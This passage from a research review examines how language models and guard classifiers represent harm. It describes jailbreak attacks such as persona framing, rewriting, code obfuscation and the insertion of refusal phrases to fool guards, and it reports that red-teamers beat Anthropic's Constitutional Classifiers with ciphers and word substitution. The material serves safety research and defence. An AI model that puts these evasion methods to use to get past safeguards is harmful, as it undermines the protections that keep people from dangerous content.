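Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In persona framing, the attacker asks the model to play a character without the usual restrictions. In rewriting, another language model repeatedly rephrases the request. In code obfuscation, the attacker disguises the request as a programming task.

They scored successful prompts of each kind along the harmfulness and refusal directions. To see what happens once the model starts answering, they also averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. They computed a new harmfulness direction for these by subtracting harmless answers from harmful ones, and a new refusal direction by subtracting harmful answers from refusals. In late layers, both directions resembled the ones computed from requests.

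| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Harmfulness signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

At face value, these results support different readings. Persona framing fits the implementation reading, because the model registers the harm before it answers but still complies. The attack interferes with the step from judgement to refusal, much as the signal g interferes with a correct h in system A.

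Rewriting a request does change the model's assessment of it. But the harmfulness signal returns strongly once the model is writing the answer, so the model can recognise this kind of harm when it is explicit. It failed to connect the rewritten request to the harm that answering it would do. Perhaps the model recognises harmful requests by their usual phrasing, which would support the view that it has the wrong concept. Or it may not have inferred what the request was leading to. Some rewritten requests may also have been fairly innocent as worded, with the harm entering only in the answer, in which case the model did not misjudge the prompt by passing it.

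Code obfuscation gives the most support to the wrong-concept reading. The model interpreted the disguised request well enough to carry it out, so misinterpretation doesn't easily explain the weak harm signal. Its rule for recognising harm apparently doesn't extend to requests in this form. The signal was also weak during the answer, though the answers were still distinguishable from harmless ones.

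The prompts in the rewriting attack activated the refusal direction, yet the model complied, so a high score along that direction evidently does not guarantee a refusal. This result, from Chua and colleagues' own measurements, contradicts one of their conclusions, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model is reading the prompt. The refusal signal was also strong while the model answered persona framing and rewriting prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that this signal comes too late, after the prompt has committed the model to complying.

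### Training the two signals to occur together

If harmfulness always brought refusal with it, an attacker would have to suppress both. HARC is a training method based on this idea. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between a request's activations and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the corresponding figure for refusal. For each harmful request, the method adds this penalty to the training error:

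max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

For harmful requests, the penalty is zero only when both similarities reach the target m. If m were 0.5, a persona prompt with a harmfulness similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4, and training would raise its refusal similarity. For harmless requests, any similarity above zero adds to the penalty. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model on written refusals and discourages changes to its answers on harmless topics.

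The training cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares the Llama results with those of ordinary refusal training, which used the same examples without the coupling penalty.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | Refusal training only | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
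| Fictional scenes | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Average attack success | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Refusal training alone brought average attack success down to 15.7%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on the coupling. Refusal training alone also did slightly better than HARC against rewriting. The coupling made more difference to code obfuscation and to harmless requests. With it, the model refused fewer harmless requests than before, whereas refusal training alone more than doubled the number refused. A large drop in attack success is therefore weaker evidence for Chua and colleagues' account of the attacks than it first appears.

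Code obfuscation was the exception. It still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama and 34.0% on Qwen, down from 41.7%. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen a signal that is already there, and the activations for these prompts were almost at right angles to both directions. In the comparison of toy classifiers, a single repair was enough when the system already contained the right answer. HARC's results fit that pattern, since it worked well except against the attack that left the weakest harmfulness signal.

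Model size may also affect how well HARC works. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced the success rate of code obfuscation from 68.8% to 24.2%. The larger model had been easier to attack, probably because it understood disguised requests better, as Chua and colleagues suggest. If it also registered more of the harm in those requests, HARC would have had more to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC, so the low attack success rates apply only to attackers who do not adapt to it.

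### Probes that learned the wording

All these measurements depend on the assumption that the harmfulness direction tracks harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes trained to detect harmful requests mostly learn how such requests are worded. The question matters in practice because Anthropic already uses probes in its Constitutional Classifiers.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of seven open models to detect harmful requests. Accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests, but it could fall to almost zero on other datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27B reached 99.4% on familiar datasets but detected only 1.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and none in HarmBench.

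A probe that guessed at random would have detected about half, so this one had learned something misleading, likely sentence form. Its harmful training examples came from a collection of questions and its harmless ones from a collection of instructions. A probe could do well on such data by treating instructions as harmless, but it would then miss the harmful requests in AdvBench, which are instructions.

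The datasets were also easy to separate by wording alone. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases, with no access to a model's activations, usually scored above 95% on familiar data. Probes on a model's first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, scored between 94% and 98%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects harm rather than wording.

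Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. A request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence pattern, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the rewrites as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process.

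### What a probe reads and what a model represents

A probe can make all these mistakes even if the model represents harm perfectly. In the earlier example with two activations, the first might track harm (4 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones) and the second might track phrasing (3 for the usual phrasing of harmful requests and −1 for other phrasing). If all the harmful requests in the training data use the usual phrasing and none of the harmless ones do, the averages are still (4, 3) and (1, −1), and the direction is still (0.6, 0.8).

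A harmful request in unfamiliar phrasing has the activations (4, −1). It scores 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, below the cut-off of 2.3, so the probe passes it. A harmless request in the phrasing of a harmful one has the activations (1, 3). It scores 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0, so the probe flags it. These are the two kinds of error that Wang and colleagues found. The first activation alone would classify both requests correctly. The probe relied on phrasing because nothing in its training data penalized doing so.

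Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most, and found harmful requests close to their harmless rewrites. The model may still have distinguished the two. If phrasing causes more variation than harm, the plot will mainly show phrasing, and a smaller difference between harmful and harmless requests could lie in a direction that the plot leaves out.

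They themselves conclude that the probes are at fault. When they asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, accuracy ranged from 96.5% to 100% on four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. This is good evidence that the models have usable information about harm that the probes missed. But the four datasets contained either ordinary harmless requests or openly harmful ones, so a model could have classified most of them correctly by noticing alarming words. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would be a harder test.

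Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, the prompt set in the HARC table. XSTest pairs harmless requests with harmful ones that contain the same alarming words, which makes wording less useful for telling them apart. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process is paired with one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

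On XSTest, the probes gave a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one in 88% to 93% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best text-only classifier did so in 73%. The activations therefore contain information about these requests that word and character counts don't capture. The four models were base models, not yet trained as chat assistants, so this information does not depend on that training.

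The advantage shrank when Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, which other researchers had written in a different way. The probes ranked 67% to 84% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the text classifier. They flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be disputable. Even so, Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to whether a request sounds harmful.

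The objection therefore applies mainly to the probes, though it may also apply to the models to some degree. Better training data can partly answer the objection to the probes. But if a model tends to represent alarming requests as harmful, even a perfect probe would reproduce that tendency. To tell a bad probe from a bad representation, researchers could train probes on many prompt sets and check whether they consistently misclassify the same requests.

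### The same doubt about the harmfulness direction

The harmfulness directions come from data much like Wang and colleagues'. Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chats. They report that Zhao and colleagues reused the harmful and harmless data from earlier work on refusal. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained with AdvBench flagged 71% to 79% of the harmless rewrites of its requests. Subtracting averages is even simpler than training a probe, and it can't exclude phrasing that differs between the harmful and harmless groups.

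Chua and colleagues' results could also have come from a direction that tracks only wording. Persona framing usually leaves the original request in plain words, so a wording signal would survive. Rewriting and code obfuscation replace those words, so the signal would drop. It would return once the model began to write an openly harmful answer, though it might stay weak if the answer were code. On this interpretation, the measurements show which attacks preserve the familiar wording and provide little evidence about whether the model registers harm.

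Zhao and colleagues' evidence is harder to explain this way. Models often refuse harmless requests because they sound alarming, so a direction that tracked only alarming words should have grouped these requests with the harmful ones. But at the last token of the request, their representations were closer to the harmless cluster. Latent Guard also detected 75% of persuasion prompts, even though persuasion changes a request's wording considerably. Sentence form could still account for part of both results, because wrongly refused requests may differ in form from the harmful requests that define the harmful cluster.

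The two papers seem to disagree about reworded requests, since persuasion often left the harmfulness signal intact but rewriting suppressed it. This may be because the rewriting attack rephrases a request until the model complies, which could select the wordings in which the model registers the least harm. The papers also tested different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The directions taken from answers have a similar weakness, because answers contain their own wording cues, such as the refusal phrases that mislead some guard models.

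### Steering along a mixed direction

Steering answers part of the objection. A probe may find information that the model never uses, but steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm, so the model uses at least some of what that direction contains. This meets Freiesleben's condition that altering a representation should disturb the predictions that depend on it.

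It is harder to tell whether harm or phrasing matters, because in the example with two activations, steering the average harmless request from (1, −1) to (4, 3) changes both. If the model then answers "Certainly", either change could be responsible. A model that judged harm entirely by phrasing would also pass Zhao and colleagues' test, because steering would make the cake request resemble a typical harmful request. The same problem arises with the toy classifiers, where a push that raises both h and c makes both systems A and B flag a harmless text.

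Researchers could use Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites to find the direction more cleanly. A harmful request and its rewrite share a sentence pattern, so subtracting one from the other cancels the pattern. In the example, (4, 3) − (1, 3) = (3, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0), and steering along it changes only the harm activation. Alarming words would still differ between a request and its rewrite, so the set should also include pairs like those in XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in both prompts. If steering along this cleaner direction still changed the model's answer about harm, wording would be a much less plausible explanation.

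### Evidence that does not rely on a direction

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set those weights to zero. They did not use probes or directions. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer, even under strong attacks.

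The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Orgad and colleagues measured this from the models' answers, including how accurately the models told harmful requests from harmless ones. At first the models tended to refuse even these tasks, so the researchers had to get around the refusals to see that the abilities remained. They also found they could impair refusal without affecting the production of harmful answers, and vice versa.

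So recognising harm, refusing and producing harmful content depend on largely different weights. The separation was much clearer in models with safety training than in those without it. The separation makes Zhao and colleagues' account more plausible, because a jailbreak could interfere with a model's refusal while leaving its recognition of harm intact. It does not establish that the model recognises the harm in any particular jailbreak.

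Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, got a similar result by asking models directly. Some models retrained to comply with harmful requests still judged those requests harmful. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, these models have the competence to recognise harm but don't use it to decide whether to help.

But a question about harm may prompt a judgement that the model doesn't make when it only receives the request. GPT-3 likewise recognised the death in the garden scene only when asked to go through the text step by step. To find out what a model registers while complying, researchers still need to compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They could apply the same persona framing, rewriting or code obfuscation to harmful and harmless requests with matched wording. If the harmful ones still scored higher along a direction drawn from matched pairs, neither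 the wording nor the attack's text would easily explain the difference.

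## Guard models that read a refusal phrase as a sign of safety

Probes can mistake the usual phrasing of harmful requests for harm itself when nothing in their training data penalises the mistake, and guard models learn from similar data. Feng and colleagues traced the problem for one cue, a refusal, from the training data to the finished guards and then removed most of it. When they added a sentence of refusal to harmful responses and changed nothing else, the guard model WildGuard passed more than half of the responses it had caught before.

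### How a refusal came to predict safety

WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset that Rao and colleagues built. A guard that checks responses needs examples of both good and bad answers to harmful prompts. To get them, Rao and colleagues sent prompts to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. In each resulting pair, one response refuses and is harmless, while the other complies and is usually harmful, so the guard can't learn from the pair alone whether to detect compliance or harm. Other developers create the same problem by taking harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training.

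Feng and colleagues counted the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the training set of a guard called GuardReasoner.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

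A guard could ignore the content of these responses, flag every one that doesn't refuse, and still agree with 89% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

The zero in the table may partly reflect how the labelling worked. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the labels. With the classification prompt they published, GPT-4 would judge whether a response was harmful only if it did not consider the response a refusal.

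Their instructions to human annotators are clearer. A response that first refuses and then answers anyway counts as compliance, and the annotators judge its content like any other. A harmful response with an added refusal is therefore still harmful by the developers' rules. The rules also mean that Feng and colleagues counted refusals, not refusal phrases. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses may open with a refusal and then comply, so the phrase may predict safety slightly less reliably than the zero suggests.

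Rao and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in an early version of their classifier, which misjudged answers that hesitate or warn before helping. They had GPT-4 write more of these answers, but most of the types they asked for were answers to harmless requests that only sound alarming. This gave the classifier more examples of reluctant language labeled harmless.

### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

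Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families. They chose three refusals common in WildGuardMix and inserted each one between sentences of a harmful response, at the start, middle or end. As a control, they inserted three neutral sentences, one of them an unrelated fact, at the start.

The table gives the results for sentences inserted at the start of 282 harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set. A response counts as flipped if the guard caught the original and at least one of the three added sentences changed the verdict to harmless. All percentages are out of the 282 responses, including those the guard never caught.

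| Guard (billions of parameters) | Caught before | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7) | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner (1) | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner (8) | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3 (1) | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3 (8) | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
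| Qwen3Guard (8) | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8) | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4) | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which were trained on the two audited datasets, were the most vulnerable families overall. GuardReasoner made the error even though it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The two Nemotron guards reacted barely more to refusals than to neutral sentences. They were trained on Aegis 2.0, which includes 5,200 synthetic harmless responses that refuse directly, offer other help, explain the danger or steer the conversation elsewhere. When many harmless responses contain no flat refusal, training rewards a guard less for detecting refusals and more for using the content.

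The guards also differ in their base models and training methods, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. To test the cause directly, researchers could train the same model twice on WildGuardMix, once with harmful responses that contain refusals and once without them.

The size of the guard also matters. Feng and colleagues compared a small and a large version of three guards on two test sets, with the refusal in each of the three positions. The small version did worse in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average gap was about 7 percentage points. A larger model probably judges the content more reliably, so it depends less on the refusal. But WildGuard is one of the larger guards and had the highest rate in the table, which suggests that training data matter more than size.

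LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard also reacted to these sentences, although only their developers know what data they were trained on. By the transfer test, this suggests that many training sets share the cue. The evidence is weak for the 8-billion-parameter versions, whose rates were only about 2 points higher for refusals than for neutral sentences.

### A non-robust feature that people can read

The refusal cue comes close to the definition of a non-robust feature that Ilyas and colleagues gave for images. Let y be +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and let f be −1 if the response contains a refusal and +1 if it doesn't. About half the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are refusals, so f already has a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. If every refusal contains the phrase and no other response does, the average of y·f is

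(10,651 + 8,341 − 2,294) / 21,286 = 0.78

This makes the refusal phrase a very useful feature. Adding a refusal to a harmful response changes y·f from +1 to −1. The average over the whole dataset falls to almost exactly 0 if an attacker can only add refusals, and to −1 if the attacker can also delete them. A non-robust feature is formally defined as one whose average falls below 0, so the phrase meets the definition in the second case and comes close to meeting it in the first.

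Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which changes we allow. Ilyas and colleagues limited how much the pixels in a photograph could change, but text has no agreed equivalent. A one-sentence refusal adds little to the length of a long response but may double the length of a short one. The change in meaning could be large, because the refusal contradicts everything after it.

The analogy with images also fails because people can read the refusal phrase, which makes this error easier to diagnose than a panda classified as a gibbon. With photographs, it was hard to rule out that the network was using a real pattern that people can't see. Here people can see both the refusal and the harmful content, and they know that the refusal doesn't make the content harmless. A response is normally harmless because the model has refused, and the phrase is only a sign of that refusal.

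The guards seem to react partly to what the phrase means. Feng and colleagues tested WildGuard with progressively fuller versions of a refusal. An apology alone flipped the verdict on 7.12% of the harmful responses, an apology with a bare statement of inability flipped 16.01%, and the complete refusal flipped 37.72%. A fragment from the end of the same sentence, which contains no refusal, flipped none. A guard that only counted suspicious or reassuring words would not obviously produce this pattern.

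But familiar wording also matters. Two other refusals, which seem just as complete, flipped only 14.95% and 7.12% of WildGuard's verdicts. The most effective sentences may be closer to those in the model's training data.

Feng and colleagues built this attack from ordinary sentences and did not need to calculate it from a network's weights. A chatbot may produce the same combination without an attacker, because models sometimes refuse and then answer anyway. WildGuard was vulnerable wherever the refusal appeared, not only at the start, where it might also mislead a person skimming the response. On a second test set, WildGuard's highest rate was 59.39%, with the refusal at the very end.

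### Switching off the shortcut

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They left the weights as they were and learned an on/off switch for each attention head and each neuron in the layers between them. The procedure worked towards two goals:

- With the selected components off, the guard should still give its usual verdicts on 150 ordinary responses.
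- With every switch reversed, so that only the selected components were on, it should reproduce the mistaken verdicts on about 300 responses with added refusals.

A penalty kept the number of selected components low. The procedure took a few hours per guard on one GPU, and Feng and colleagues then permanently disabled the selected components.

They repaired seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models because these had little to repair. The average share of harmful responses for which a refusal could flip the guard's verdict fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, slightly below the 4.2% that neutral sentences had flipped in the same guards before the repair. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. GuardReasoner improved less, and its smaller version still failed on 11.70%. The repair used only refusals at the start of a response, but it also reduced failures when the refusal came in the middle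 or at the end, and on a dataset that wasn't used for the repair.

Normal detection changed little on average. The F1 score for harm went from 75.26% to 74.96%, and the guards that also label refusals still recognised real ones about as well as before. The repair had a drawback for some guards, though. The small LlamaGuard3 caught 77.30% of harmful responses afterwards, up from 64.18%, but its F1 score fell slightly. These figures imply that the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. Part of its improvement may therefore come from flagging more responses overall, as may have happened with Redwood's injury classifier.

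The repair disabled 0.7% of the components in the larger Qwen3Guard but 8.6% of those in WildGuard. The shortcut does not sit in a separate part that can be removed cleanly. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, refusals at the start no longer flipped any verdict, but the guard caught only 30.14% of harmful responses even without those refusals. When they switched off only attention heads, normal detection survived, but refusals still flipped 16.01% of verdicts.

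### What a cheap repair says about the concept

The repair supports the implementation reading because it taught most of these guards nothing about harm. For the guards that answer directly, the repair's targets were the guards' own earlier verdicts, and the correct verdicts among them were on ordinary responses. No target paired a harmful response containing a refusal phrase with the correct label. Once the selected components were turned off, the guards usually classified such responses correctly, so the remaining components must already have been able to do this. These guards resemble system C, where deleting the cue leaves a working detector.

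Similar evidence comes from AI agents. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that probes on internal representations detected risky sequences of actions more reliably than guards' outputs did, although such probes may also have learned wording cues.

The guards learned the association from training labels that the refusal phrase predicted almost perfectly, which supports the concept reading. Training on the same data again would probably bring it back. A genuine refusal contains no harmful content, so a guard can classify it correctly by either the phrase or the content. The guards could therefore still have relied on the phrase, even though removing that cue reduced normal detection only slightly. Image networks differ in that robust ones tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures.

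If the guards misclassified the altered responses as refusals, their concept of harm might still be fine, because real refusals are harmless. Five of the guards label refusals separately, so this can be checked. When an added refusal changed the verdict on harm, it also changed the refusal label from "complied" to "refused" 61.6% of the time for WildGuard, but only 18.6% of the time for the larger Qwen3Guard. In the remaining cases, the refusal label usually can't explain the new verdict, so the phrase seems to have affected the judgement of harm directly. Language models already represent refusal along a separate direction, which may have given the guards an easy signal to reuse.

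How easy an error is to fix is a poor guide to whether it is a wrong concept or an implementation problem. Someone who believes that whales are fish has a wrong concept, and one sentence can correct it. The networks that had too few dimensions for their task had an implementation problem, and fixing it required a different network. The repair does show that the guards had another way to reach the right verdict, but that need not be a good understanding of harm. The repaired guards give roughly the verdicts they gave before anyone added a refusal, and those verdicts may depend on other cues. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guard models often rely too heavily on keywords that happen to correlate with a label in the training data.

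### Pairs that differ in intent

Another way to weaken a cue is to change the data so that it no longer predicts the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute, describes two guards built around this idea. The developers wrote a policy with 2,416 kinds of harmful request. For each kind, they generated harmful prompts and benign counterparts that share the topic and much of the alarming vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about how investigators recognise arson. When they disguised prompts with role-play or unusual formatting, they used the same disguises for harmful and benign prompts so that the disguise would not predict the label either.

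The toy classifiers show why this should help. Suppose a guard's score is ah + bc, where h is harm and c is alarming vocabulary, and it flags a text when the score is above 0. As before, ordinary data can't separate the two weights. But in a pair, c is 1 for both prompts. The harmless one has h at −1 and scores −a + b, so the guard passes it only if a is larger than b. A harmful prompt in innocent words has h at 1 and c at −1, so it scores a − b, which is now above 0, and the guard flags it.

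Training on harmless prompts that sound alarming therefore also protects this simple guard against harmful prompts that sound innocent. A real network is less constrained, so it could learn that certain words are harmless in a history lesson but still rely on them to judge harm everywhere else.

Training on pairs removes a guard's reliance on a cue only if the cue appears in both halves of a pair. To break the link between refusals and safety, developers would need harmful responses that contain refusals. Feng and colleagues did not compare their repair with training on such data, and HaloGuard checks only prompts, so its results provide no evidence about the refusal shortcut. Paired data also take far more work than switching off components, since HaloGuard's training set has about 1.2 million prompts. But they can teach a guard to judge intent, whereas switching off components helps only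 if the guard already has that ability.

Training on pairs of prompts may also help probes. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious intent ranked every pair of prompts correctly until the experimenters removed the most telling words. The probes then ranked fewer than 10% of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. In a small pilot, training on pairs with the same vocabulary but different intent made the probes considerably more robust to such prompts.

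### How well the pairs worked

The smaller HaloGuard model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven English test sets. The best of the other open guards compared has 7 billion parameters and averaged 87.0. HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

The developers had modelled the style of their synthetic prompts on the training portions of four of the seven datasets, so these tests were not entirely new to HaloGuard. Its two largest gains over the best competitor, of 7 and 7.9 points, were on two of those four. On the three datasets not used this way, it gained 2.7 points on one, tied on another and lost 1.3 points on the third. The main results also don't include a version of HaloGuard trained without the pairs, so we can't tell how much the pairs contributed.

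Some of the misses may not be errors. HaloGuard's developers reviewed many of its apparent mistakes against their own policy and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with wrong labels, such as a request for a joke about men. Correcting those labels lowers the miss rate to 3.1%. But another developer's policy might prohibit such jokes. In that case, the guard would have learned a different human concept of harm from the one the test measures.

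Other languages were a harder test, and the developers introduced a misleading cue themselves. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts. The guard came to associate non-Latin script with harm, and it classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. This is the reverse of the refusal shortcut, because a harmless property, the script, appeared only with the unsafe label. The developers then translated both halves of each pair.

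That fixed only part of the problem. The smaller HaloGuard still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. A model five times as large still flagged more than half in each of the two worst groups. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but by their own figures the European group had an even smaller share of harmful examples. Tsatsos found a similar problem with probes, where a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. A low false alarm rate in English is therefore a poor predictor of how a guard will treat other kinds of text.

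Pairs also can't help when the difference lies outside the text. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) wrote 24 scenarios in which circumstances make a normally safe action harmful. For example, waiting is usually safe, but not while a malicious program is encrypting a file server. Three guards that were given only the proposed action caught none of the cases, while a control that was also given the circumstances caught all of them. The guards' failure isn't evidence of a wrong concept or a faulty implementation, because their input lacked the information they needed.

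## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

HaloGuard's developers could overturn many of its apparent misses because they had a written policy to check them against. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also starts from written rules when it builds its Constitutional Classifiers. These were at first meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's prompts and another for Claude's answers.

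### From rules to training examples

The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids conversations about acquiring, producing or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or about evading the controls on them. The permitted list is much longer. It includes school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking, and vague information about chemical weapons. It also includes hacking and forging an ID, because this classifier is only meant to catch chemical weapons.

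A language model without safety training then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out refusals, so training on these examples is unlikely to produce the refusal shortcut that caused WildGuard's errors.

The developers make more of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless texts from contractors and fine-tune a language model on the whole set. The prompt classifier gives a single verdict, while the answer classifier gives a new score after every token, and the system stops Claude's answer if that score passes a threshold.

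Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the harmless synthetic examples, which come from the rules about permitted content, and found that including them improved robustness by more than 40%. These examples show the classifier what falls on the harmless side of the boundary, although they are not matched one by one with harmful examples as HaloGuard's are.

### What written rules settle

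When a classifier has only labels to learn from, people may disagree about whether it should have flagged an attacked text. Written rules give developers a standard that doesn't depend on the classifier. If the rules allow a text that gets through, the classifier worked as intended, and any fault is in the rules. If they forbid it, the classifier either learned something other than the rules or applied them badly. Redwood's injury classifier also had a written definition, but people had to apply it to each example, whereas Anthropic can change a rule and generate a new training set.

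The standard is imprecise, though, because the rules permit vague information about chemical weapons without specifying how detailed it can be. Each example's label depends on what the developers asked a language model to write, so the training data reflect how that model applied the rules.

Anthropic also trained the prompt classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever its purpose. Someone who teaches Claude a cipher for fun should be blocked, which is correct under Anthropic's instructions even though most people would not consider the exchange harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained the classifier to respond to a cue that often accompanies harm, because it could not rely on the classifier to understand what a coded message was about.

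### Results of the first system

The developers worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Someone without expertise could use one to get help with every step of a long process. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for them through red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic usually describes the total as more than 3,000. Participants could win up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result shows what a very cautious classifier can do, much as Redwood's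 result with a low threshold did.

An improved version was far less restrictive. According to Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Constitutional Classifiers*, which has the same title as the paper, it cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computation needed to run Claude rose by 23.7%.

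Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers for a week in February 2025. The classifiers withstood the attacks for five days. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and by the end four had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included using ciphers and replacing incriminating words with innocuous ones. The low success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts had therefore not ruled out a universal jailbreak by people who could adapt to the classifiers.

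Some of the successes in the earlier, private programme may not have been mistakes by the classifiers. The graders compared each answer with a list of details taken from an unguarded model's answers, not with the constitution. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring participants mostly exploited this list by asking innocent-sounding versions of the questions, or by requesting answers so long that some of the listed details were bound to appear. These answers could score well while containing mostly general knowledge, which the constitution may well permit.

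One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier correctly flagged an answer. The flaw was clearly in the implementation, because the rest of the system was too slow to act on the flag. Fixing it required no change to what the classifier had learned.

### Where the classifier departed from its rules

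False alarms are better evidence about the learned concept because it is easier to tell what the rules require in those cases. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. The rules don't forbid difficult chemistry, so the classifiers seem to have treated technical language as a sign of danger.

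Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to limited capability, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same level of robustness. On this account, a small model has roughly the right concept but can't identify what a technical text is about. But if it relies on the text's vocabulary instead, it resembles system C, and making it larger gives more weight to h.

Performance also depended on the starting model. Classifiers built from a base model did better than those built from a model already trained to be a harmless assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the assistant already had its own idea of harm, perhaps treating every discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicted with the narrower rules. If so, some of a classifier's errors may come from a concept it had before it was trained on the rules. But classifiers built from a model trained to help with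 anything also did worse than those built from the base model, so an inherited idea of harm may not be the whole explanation.

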